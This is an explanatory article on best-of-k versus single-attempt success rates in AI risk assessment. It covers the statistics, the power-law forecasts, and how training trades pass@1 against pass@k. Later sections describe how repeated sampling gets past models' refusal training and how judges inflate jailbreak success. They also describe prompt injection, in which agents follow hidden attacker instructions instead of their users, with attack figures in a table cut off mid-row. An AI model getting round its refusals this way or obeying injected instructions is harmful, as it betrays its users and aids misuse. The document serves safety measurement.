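# Best-of-k and single-attempt success rates in AI risk assessment

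## Two ways to score the same system

AI developers and outside testers measure what a system can do by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. The count depends on how many tries the system gets at each task and whether one success is enough. A single-attempt success rate is the chance that one try works. A best-of-k success rate is the chance that at least one of k tries works, and it is usually a good deal higher. Someone using the system to break into a computer may need to succeed only once in many tries, while a business that lets it process refunds needs nearly every refund to be correct. The same system can therefore look unreliable by one measure and dangerous by the other, so people assessing AI risk have to decide which measure fits the harm they are worried about.

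### Why a test result is a probability

Repeated attempts are only useful because AI systems don't do the same thing every time. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one according to those probabilities, so asking the same question twice will usually produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. In theory this removes chance altogether, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial models still vary at that setting.

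The variation matters more when the model works as an agent, running commands or calling other programs over many steps and reacting to the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software repairs, with each of twelve set-ups attempting the whole set ten times. Although nothing changed between rounds, the share of repairs completed differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a set-up's best and worst rounds. One set-up's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Two runs at the same repair often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended up with different strategies. Setting the temperature to 0 did not help, which the paper attributes to details of the computing, such as rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests together.

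A test score is an estimate of a probability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses the standard statistical model, in which a system has an unknown true probability p of succeeding at a given task. Each attempt is like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p, and a tester who sees c successes in n attempts estimates p as c/n. The value of p depends on the whole setup, including the software around the model and the grader that decides what counts as success, so another agent can have a different p on the same task. A string of failures does not show that p is zero, because a system with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail all of its first ten attempts about 90% of the time.

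### Three scores from the same runs

An attempt, from here on, means one complete run at a task, from a fresh start to success, failure or the end of its budget. Testers compute three scores from a set of attempts:

- pass@1, the single-attempt success rate, is the probability that one attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a test. For a single task it is just p.
- pass@k, the best-of-k success rate, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for a single task pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
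- pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the all-of-k success rate, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which for a single task is p^k.

If a system succeeds half the time, ten independent attempts all fail with probability 1 in 1,024, and all succeed with the same probability. Its best-of-10 rate is therefore 99.9% and its all-of-10 rate is 0.1%.

| Attempts (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
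|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The 99.9% is the right number for anyone who needs one working result and can discard the failures, such as a programmer who asks for ten versions of a repair and keeps one that passes the tests, or an intruder looking for a single way in. The 50% is the right number for a shop whose customers each get one conversation with the system, because half of them will leave without what they came for. The 0.1% matters to a firm that needs ten payments in a row to go through correctly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent.

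A best-of-k figure means little without its k. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, illustrates this with dice in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. If a six counts as a pass, an ordinary die has a pass@10 above 83%. Brooker thinks testers should rarely use the measure. Others disagree, and the dispute directly affects risk judgements. Even those who disagree with him should want to know why a tester chose ten attempts and not two or a thousand.

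Real systems show the same spread in a milder form. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models twenty attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Every attempt began from the same restored database and passed only if automatic checks found that the right records had changed and no others. Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, had a pass@1 of 51.7%, close to that of the imaginary half-the-time system. It completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts and 10.93% of them all twenty times. A system with an even chance of success on every task would have scored almost 100% and almost 0%. Qwen's figures are less extreme because a given model is nearly certain to complete some real tasks and nearly certain to fail others. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt rate,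 66.5%, and completed 47.53% of the tasks on all twenty attempts. Its lead over Qwen is about 15 percentage points on single attempts and almost 37 on completing a task all twenty times.

To measure pass@10 directly, a tester would have to run many separate batches of ten. The standard method is cheaper. The tester makes n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, counts the c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would have contained a success. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, there are C(n, k) groups altogether, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of failures. The estimate is

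pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

which the tester then averages over the tasks. The same counting gives pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose a tester makes four attempts, A, B, C and D, and only A and B succeed. The attempts form six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Every pair except CD contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. Only AB contains two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%.

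Putting c/n in place of p and computing 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. Here it gives 75%, which is the true answer for a system that succeeds half the time. But the tester does not know p, and the same system could easily have produced one success or three. The estimate would then be 44% or 94%, and 44% is further below 75% than 94% is above it. Over many repetitions of this four-attempt test, this method averages 68.75%, while the counting formula averages exactly 75%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the counting formula and warned against the simpler method for this reason.

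The paper by Chen and colleagues, then at OpenAI, also made pass@k a standard score. They credit the idea to *SPoC*, a 2019 paper by Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, whose system turned plain-language outlines of programs into code. Kulal and colleagues had test cases to check each candidate program, so their system could search through alternatives. Its best single guess worked 25.6% of the time, and a search with a budget of 100 tries raised that to 44.7%. Chen and colleagues tested a model called Codex on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. In both studies, a computer could easily check the answers, and the wrong ones harmed nobody.

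The all-of-k rate came from a different line of work. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested agents as customer-service staff for an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline, with a second model playing the customer. They argued that pass@k suits the "discovery" of solutions but that tasks like customer service call for a measure of reliability, so they proposed pass^k. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than a quarter of them on all eight of eight attempts.

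### Lucky once

Risk assessors start from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, with what resources, by what route and against what target. They also separate misuse risk, the risk that people use an AI system to cause harm on purpose, from autonomy risk, the risk that a system causes harm by its own actions without anyone intending it. The argument for best-of-k scores applies first to misuse. If a system succeeds half the time, an attacker with ten tries will succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. The defender has to stop all ten tries, and does so only 0.1% of the time. The attacker's best-of-k rate is always 100% minus the defender's all-of-k rate.

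The Irish Republican Army (IRA) expressed the same idea in 1984. On 12 October, its bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton during the Conservative Party's conference, killing five people and narrowly missing the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The IRA's statement that day, as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, conceded that the group had been unlucky but added that "we only have to be lucky once," while Thatcher's side "will have to be lucky always." The republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016) prints the same words.

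One of the best-known versions of this argument in computer security comes from Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, which uses an IRA man as the attacker. Anderson imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year and so finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, has ten million hours of testing in the same year. Anderson says Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. The stated rates in fact give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, so the defender's position is worse than Anderson claimed. With either figure, Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy and still probably misses the bug Paddy found.

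By 2009 the idea was familiar enough for Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, to present it on a slide as common knowledge: the intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise the whole enterprise. Anderson's attacker and Bejtlich's intruder benefit from having many possible points of attack, whereas pass@k describes repeated attempts at the same task. The arithmetic is similar, and people who apply the old saying to AI tend to mean both.

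In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, applies the argument to AI, but only for some attackers. The company writes that it fits criminals who attack many systems, can retry against each, suffer little when they fail and do not mind which victim falls. It fits badly when a skilled group, often one working for a state, is after one particular live system. A failed attempt there can alert the defenders or close off the route for good, so the group needs a high chance of success within very few tries. The choice of k should therefore depend on the threat model. Published tests of hacking ability have no standard value for k. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) list earlier tests that used 3, 5, 10, 12 and 30 attempts.

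With autonomy risk, the repetition comes from ordinary use, and there may be no attacker. Here p is the chance that the system does something harmful in one run, and k is the number of runs in which it has the opportunity. The people who deploy the system need all k runs to go well.

### What the simple argument takes for granted

If a system works half the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024, which would give an attacker with ten attempts a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Independence, which is one of several conditions for using that figure, means that the tenth attempt still has an even chance of success after nine failures. But a system that failed because it lacked a necessary fact may well lack it on the next attempt too.

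Best-of-k also assumes that an attacker loses little by failing. That was not true in Brighton, where the bomber hid the device 24 days before it went off and later went to prison. Each run of an AI agent uses computing time, which may or may not be a trivial expense, so Irregular wants testers to report the expected cost per success alongside the success rate.

Best-of-k scoring also assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. Wei and colleagues distinguish non-stateful targets, which an attacker can reset or copy so that every attempt starts from the same place, from stateful targets, which failed attempts change. A stolen program file on the attacker's own machine is non-stateful, while a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords is stateful. Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for stateful targets in their formal model of an attack. In reply to the Defender's Dilemma,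 Bejtlich likewise argues that the intruder faces a dilemma too, because the defender needs to spot only one sign of the intrusion to start responding, and a bigger intrusion leaves more signs.

Finally, the attacker has to be able to tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues noted that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of the k samples. Outside a benchmark, the attacker needs some other way to check the outputs, called a verifier. Wei and colleagues think hacking often comes with a good one, because intruders can usually tell when they have got in. Without a verifier, the attacker whose system succeeds half the time has ten outputs, about five of them good, and has to choose one at random. The chance of choosing a good one is 50%, the same as with a single attempt.

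## How success grows with the number of attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. The best-of-k rate is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. For small p, this rate at first grows almost in proportion to k. If a system succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, its chance of at least one success is just under 1% in ten attempts and 9.5% in a hundred. The chance reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000.

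### The trouble with averages

This formula applies to one task with one value of p. A benchmark score averages over many tasks, so putting it into the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

Running each task once cannot distinguish a system that has a 5% chance of success on every task from one that always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others. Both score 5% on single attempts. The first system fails a given task a hundred times in a row with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so its best-of-100 rate is 99.4%. The second system's best-of-100 rate is 5%, and its success rate would still be 5% after a million attempts.

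Most real systems fall somewhere between the two. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use an artificial case in which a system has a 30% chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half. Its average single-attempt success rate is 15%. If it had a 15% chance on every task, its best-of-10 rate would be 80%. The actual rate is 49%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%.

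*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) includes a proof that when tasks differ in difficulty, the best-of-k rate is always lower than the figure calculated from the average p. Extra attempts add little on easy tasks, which an earlier attempt has usually solved, or on tasks far harder than average. So 1 − (1 − p)^k with an average p is an upper limit on the best-of-k rate, and is sometimes far above the actual rate.

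### From a spread of difficulty to a power law

A better calculation accounts for how p varies from task to task. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1 using two parameters, α and β. The density of tasks with success probability p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and the average p is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density rises steeply towards p = 0, so the benchmark contains many tasks on which the system succeeds only rarely.

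Suppose a tester picks a task at random from such a benchmark, without knowing its p. The first attempt fails with probability β/(α + β). That failure is evidence that the task is one of the harder ones. To take it into account, the tester multiplies the density by 1 − p, which simply adds 1 to β. After j failures, then, the next attempt fails with probability (β + j)/(α + β + j). The chance that all k attempts fail is the product of these terms:

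β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

Each term equals 1 − α/(α + β + j), which is close to 1 − α/j once j is large. Multiplying many such terms gives roughly e^(−α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)). The sum in the exponent grows like the natural logarithm of k, so the whole product shrinks like k^(−α). Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write the product exactly, using the Gamma function Γ (an extension of the factorial to fractions), as

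expected failure rate = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)],

which for large k approaches Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × k^(−α). They needed it to estimate how often a model's refusals give way under many requests.

With α = 0.2 and β = 3.8 the average is again 5%, so this system can be set beside the other two.

| Attempts (k) | 5% chance on every task | Beta spread, average 5% | Always solves 5% of tasks, never the rest |
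|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 23.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 49.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 67.9% | 5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 79.7% | 5% |

A relationship like k^(−α) is a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the failure rate by the same number, about 1.6 when α = 0.2. This is much slower than exponential decline, in which halving the failure rate takes a fixed number of extra attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* points out that under a power law, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. For α = 0.2 that is 32 times as many, and the next halving takes 32 times as many again.

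The average failure rate follows a power law, even though the failure rate on every single task falls exponentially, because tasks need very different numbers of attempts. After k attempts, the system has almost certainly solved the tasks whose p is well above 1/k, and has probably not solved those whose p is well below it. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k, which under a Beta distribution is proportional to (1/k)^α. The tasks that remain are the ones that need many more attempts. In the Beta example, if the system has failed a task 100 times, it has only a 0.19% chance of solving it on the next attempt, compared with 5% at the start.

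The Beta distribution is convenient here but not essential. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove, under mild conditions, that the power law appears if and only if the density of tasks near p = 0 also follows a power law. The shape of the distribution among easier tasks makes no difference at large k. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) has a short derivation of the "if" half. If some tasks are impossible for the system, the curve flattens out at the share of tasks that are possible, however many attempts the system makes.

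### Repeated sampling in coding and mathematics

*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, made curves of success rate against number of attempts well known. The researchers gave openly available models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in several sets of maths and programming questions. They also used SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults where a project's own tests check each repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of these faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

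Their weakest models gained the most. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on maths problems over the same number of attempts. Both gains would have been far larger if p were the same for every problem. A 0.02% chance on every problem would give Gemma-2B a success rate of about 86% after 10,000 attempts, rather than 7.1%.

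Brown and colleagues noticed that many of their curves were close to power laws but did not explain why. They fitted the logarithm of the success rate, which behaves like the failure rate once most tasks are solved. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data. They found the expected exponential decline on each of 128 maths problems, and the distribution of p across the problems had the heavy tail near zero that their theorem requires. They found the same in records of attempts to get past the safety training of several commercial models. One model in those records, Llama 3 8B, had not followed a power law. The theory explains this too, because every harmful request in the set succeeded against that model within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very hard cases to slow the curve.

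More recent scores fit the theory closely. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, sampled 256 answers from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each problem in OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level questions. The model scored 28.5% with one attempt, 61.4% with 16 and 78.5% with 256. Each of the eight doublings from k = 1 to k = 256 removed between 13% and 15% of the remaining failures. That corresponds to an α of about 0.22, so halving the failures takes roughly 25 times as many attempts. If the model had had the same 28.5% chance on every problem, it would have reached 99.5% by the sixteenth attempt.

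Maths scores of this kind depend only on the final answer, so a model with thousands of attempts may get it right by luck. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for this by hand on the 25 hardest school-level problems that one model had solved, those with a success rate under 5%. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer was supported by sound reasoning. Guessing does not seem to explain much of the gain from extra attempts, at least on those problems.

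All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Curves that run to hundreds or thousands of attempts are hard to find for the newest commercial models. The office-task study by Li and colleagues, which included Claude Opus 5, stopped at twenty attempts. The mathematics does not depend on a model's size, but the value of α depends on the model and the tasks, so a figure of 0.2 cannot be assumed to apply to a frontier model attempting a cyberattack.

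### Predicting many attempts from a few

The counting formula from the previous section works only when the tester has made at least k attempts at each task. Someone who wants the best-of-10,000 rate but can run only fifty attempts per task has to extrapolate.

Kazdan and colleagues list several problems with the obvious way to predict scores at larger k, which is to plot the scores for small k on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through them. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. Power laws also hold only at large k, so a line through the early points may have the wrong slope. In their tests, the extended lines often gave impossible success rates above 100%.

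They and Schaeffer and colleagues both recommend estimating the spread of difficulty first and then calculating the curve from it. However, a task with p below 1/n will usually show no successes in n attempts, and these are the tasks that matter at large k. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by choosing a distribution that puts the right share of tasks in the range where successes are too rare to see. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, the method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line method's, and it needed between 100 and 10,000 times less computing for the same accuracy.

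Kazdan and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Schaeffer's, found that this method tends to underestimate success at large k. They instead fit the Beta distribution directly to the raw counts of successes and attempts, and they give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, because knowing whether an easy task has a p of 25% or 75% doesn't help predict success at k = 1,000. In one synthetic test, they predicted the best-of-1,000 rate on 64 tasks from 256 attempts in all. Their typical error was about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with about 17 points for the earlier method with attempts spread evenly. That test favoured their method because the difficulties were drawn from a Beta distribution. But their predictions were also the closest on real records with 10,000 attempts at each problem, covering coding, maths and attempts to defeat refusals. For some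 models, the squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

Kazdan and colleagues could not check their predictions for tasks where p is below 1 in 10,000, and they say that AI companies need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude higher than theirs. Their model treats every attempt as independent, so it doesn't describe an attacker who studies each failure and changes approach.

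*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that n attempts at each task determine only the averages over tasks of p, p², and so on up to p^n, whereas the best-of-k rate depends on all the averages up to p^k. For the two systems that both score 5%, one attempt per task gives the tester only the average p, so the best-of-100 rate could be 5% or 99.4%. Running more tasks once each would not help. A second attempt at each task would distinguish these two systems, because the first would succeed both times on 0.25% of tasks and the second on 5%, but other pairs of systems would still produce the same results.

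A forecast beyond n therefore always rests partly on an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The paper argues only against publishing such a forecast without the full range of values that the same data would allow. This seems clearly right for a risk assessment, because a reader given a forecast of 20% needs to know if the data are compatible with anything from 10% to 90%.

### What zero successes can rule out

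Often the tester sees no successes. This limits how large p can be, but doesn't show that p is zero. The tester can reasonably reject any value of p that would give n failures in a row less than a 5% chance. The largest value not rejected solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n this value is close to 3/n. After n attempts without a success, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

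| Attempts, all failures | Largest p not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on competitive programming problems, and none solved a single one, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The rule puts p below 0.03% for any one of those problems.

If a tester makes n attempts without a success, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate per attempt is about 3/n. At that rate, the chance of n failures in a row is 5%, so an attacker who makes another n attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes in 10,000 attempts therefore cannot rule out that an attacker who makes 10,000 more will very probably succeed. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success over k attempts is below 10%, a tester needs about 28 times k attempts without a success.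 For an attacker with 1,000 tries, that means roughly 28,000 attempts at the same task. The same calculation applies to rare harmful behaviour across a large deployment.

Spreading the attempts over many tasks weakens the conclusion further. A hundred different tasks, each run once without success, put the average p below about 3%, but any one task could still have a success rate of up to 95% and have failed by chance.

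The rule also applies only to the setup that the tester used. A better prompt, better tools or more computing per attempt can change p, and failures under the old conditions, however many, don't set a limit on p under the new ones. Even for an unchanged setup, *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which uses 2,048 answers to each of 30 problems from a 2026 maths competition, warns that unobserved successes "may be rare rather than impossible".

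### Training for the first attempt

Retries help only if the attempts differ. Wei and colleagues argue that in hacking, when a success is easy to recognise, the gain from repeated attempts depends mainly on how varied they are. A common kind of training seems to reduce that variety.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers have a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, then adjust the model to make outputs like the successful ones more likely. This raises pass@1. Yue and colleagues compared models trained this way with their base models on maths, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model led the trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.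 In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the reversal to polarisation, in which training raises the success rate on some tasks towards 100% and lowers it on others. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on one task and a 5% chance on another, and training changes these to 90% and 0.1%. Its average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, while its average pass@100 falls from 99.7% to 55%.

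Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that it often is. Liu treats a model as choosing at random among a set of strategies. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so favouring one strategy means using another less. If each strategy is the only one that works on some tasks, every gain in pass@1 must lower success on at least one task. For the base model to overtake the trained model at large k, success must also fall on the hardest tasks. Liu shows that the condition about strategies can fail. If one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every task, training can favour it without lowering success on any task.

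Experiments suggest that much of the loss comes from current training methods. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the problems instead of 5 raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model made eight attempts at each problem in a pass. If even one of the eight succeeds, its chance of success per attempt is probably high enough that success within 256 attempts is almost certain, so more training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 and only narrows the range of answers. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers concentrated training on problems with few or no successes, pass@256 matched or beat the base model on all four of their test sets. On OlympiadBench, pass@1 was about 2.5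 points lower than with a standard method.

Training with help from a stronger model also seems to avoid the trade-off. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 from training with a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the limit of the base model's ability. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked answers beat its base model at every k they plotted.

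Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect in current frontier systems is uncertain. But the effect is possible there, so pass@1 can't safely be used to predict how two versions of a model would rank at k = 1,000. When a developer releases the weights of both the base and the trained version, an attacker who can make many attempts can use whichever does better at that number of attempts, which may be the one with the lower single-attempt score.

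## Repeated requests and a model's refusals

Developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests, so a person who wants to misuse one needs the model to comply and its help to work. Suppose a model complies on 2% of tries and one compliant answer in ten is good enough to use. After 100 tries, the person has an 87% chance of at least one compliant answer but only an 18% chance of a usable one. Refusal tests measure only compliance, so a high compliance rate on them is not a probability of harm.

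The standard score is the attack success rate, or ASR. A tester takes a list of harmful requests, tries to get the model to answer each one, and uses a judge, often another AI model, to decide whether the answer is harmful. ASR@1 is the share of requests that succeed when each gets one try. ASR@k is the share for which at least one of k tries succeeds. It is the same measure as pass@k, with harmful requests as the tasks. Because ASR@k counts requests rather than answers, a request that draws 99 refusals and one harmful answer adds as much to ASR@100 as one the model answers every time.

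### Forecasting a thousand tries from a hundred

Most tests of refusals are too small to measure ASR at large k directly, so Feng and colleagues used the Beta distribution and its power law to forecast it. They tested 159 harmful requests with 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge. For each combination, they forecast ASR@1000 from 100 tries per request and compared the forecast with the measured value. The average error was 1.66 percentage points.

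The simple method is to put each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^1000. This method, which also underestimates pass@k, had an average error of 12.04 points. It assumes that a request that failed 100 times will always fail, but some of these requests succeed in the next 900 tries. In one combination, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the target, the measured ASR@1000 was 92.6%. The simple method gave 77.2%, and Feng and colleagues forecast 89.4%.

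Their preferred formula starts from the rate measured at n tries and shrinks the remaining failures:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, ten times as many tries cut the failures from 40% to about 20%, so ASR@1000 is about 80%. The formula can also be used to estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For one combination, its estimate for reaching 95% was 466 tries, and the true number was 484. For another, its estimate was 382, and the true number was 320.

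In all 12 combinations, at least 72% of the requests had succeeded by the thousandth try, so there were plenty of successes to estimate α from. The results provide little evidence about a model that complies with only a few requests in a hundred, which is probably the case where a developer would most want a forecast.

### How much depends on the judge

A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's refusals. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeated harmful requests without using a jailbreak. They sent 50 requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and collected 100 answers to each. They used the default temperature in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In a separate test with one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes.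 With 100 answers per request, the results depended heavily on the judge.

| Test for a harmful answer | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| The answer contains no stock refusal phrase | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences gives it a high risk score | 80% |
| A language model finds it specific and convincing | 50% |
| A researcher reads the answers | about 42% |

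The first test passes incoherent text unless it contains a phrase like "I cannot help". The language model's verdicts mostly matched the human reading, but that reading was one author's informal judgement. Llama 2 is also old, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models.

The rise from zero matters more than the exact figure. If every request had a 0.54% chance of success per try, ASR@100 would be 42%, yet a test that tried each of the 50 requests once would find no successes about three times in four. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that refusal training may make harmful answers improbable without ruling them out. They leave open whether some of the extra successes are nonsense that the judge wrongly counted as harmful.

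More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless ones. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in k tries is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 39.5% for 50 tries (an example from Nguyen and colleagues), and for 100 tries the tester would report an ASR@100 of 63% for this model. Keeping the ASR@100 below 5% would require a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one harmless answer in 2,000. Missed successes usually distort ASR@k less, because when a request succeeds several times, the judge needs to catch only one of the successes.

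A judge's errors are rarely independent. It may misread one kind of answer every time, which can inflate the score of whichever attack method produces that kind. In the main part of their study, Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attack methods on three models. One method had a success rate of 96.0% when the judge looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when the judge was a language model. The researchers read 50 answers that this method drew from one model, and 31 merely restated the request.

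### Any success or every success

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, use the opposite scoring rule, counting a jailbreak as successful only if all k evaluations find a harmful answer. In their experiments, the judge is largely re-evaluating the same answer, so the rule mostly removes borderline answers that the judge labels inconsistently. A tester could also apply the rule to k fresh answers from the model, which would make the score an all-of-k rate.

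ASR@k measures how likely a persistent attacker is to get at least one harmful answer. It is the right measure when one answer is enough, as it may be for someone who wants a set of instructions. The all-success rule measures whether an attacker can rely on a particular jailbreak, which matters to someone who sells it to others or builds it into a fraud that needs thousands of compliant answers. The rule would be badly misleading as a general safety score, because a model that gave harmful answers nine times in ten would have only a 35% chance of giving ten in a row, so it would usually pass.

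A tester can sensibly count a request as broken if any of 100 answers is harmful, and count an answer as harmful only if three separate verdicts agree. If each verdict has an independent 1% chance of wrongly calling a harmless answer harmful, all three would be wrong for one harmless answer in a million. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time, repeating the verdict doesn't help, and the tester needs a different judge.

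### Why the curves don't combine into one score

Which of two attack methods has the higher ASR can depend on the number of tries. Feng and colleagues compared two methods against GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower ASR@1 had overtaken the other by the fifteenth try. Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal when they allowed each method at most five answers per request. One method led another by 64% to 32% under the original settings but trailed it by 16% to 66% after the change. The change also left the first method with fewer starting points for its search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

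What counts as a "try" also varies between methods. In the original comparison, one method got a single answer per request and the other up to 25. Some methods need extra models to prepare or select their inputs, and a count of answers leaves out that computation.

Averaging the methods' success rates at a fixed k would still not produce a useful robustness score, because an attacker can use more than one method. If two methods each succeed on 40% of requests, an attacker who tries both will succeed on between 40% and 80%, depending on how much the two sets of requests overlap. The 40% average is therefore the lowest success rate that attacker could have.

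Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparisons of unlike things. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and declined to pool the results, partly because the studies used different judges and threat models. Ulurmak and Kurban want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance and oppose reducing the evidence to a single safety score. A risk assessor therefore needs a separate curve of success rate against number of attempts for each method, along with the judge used and the cost of each attempt.

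### Developers' figures for prompt injection

Some developers now publish such curves for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that an AI agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. The table gives figures for Anthropic's Claude models reported in VentureBeat, a technology news site, and in two articles from The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

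| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
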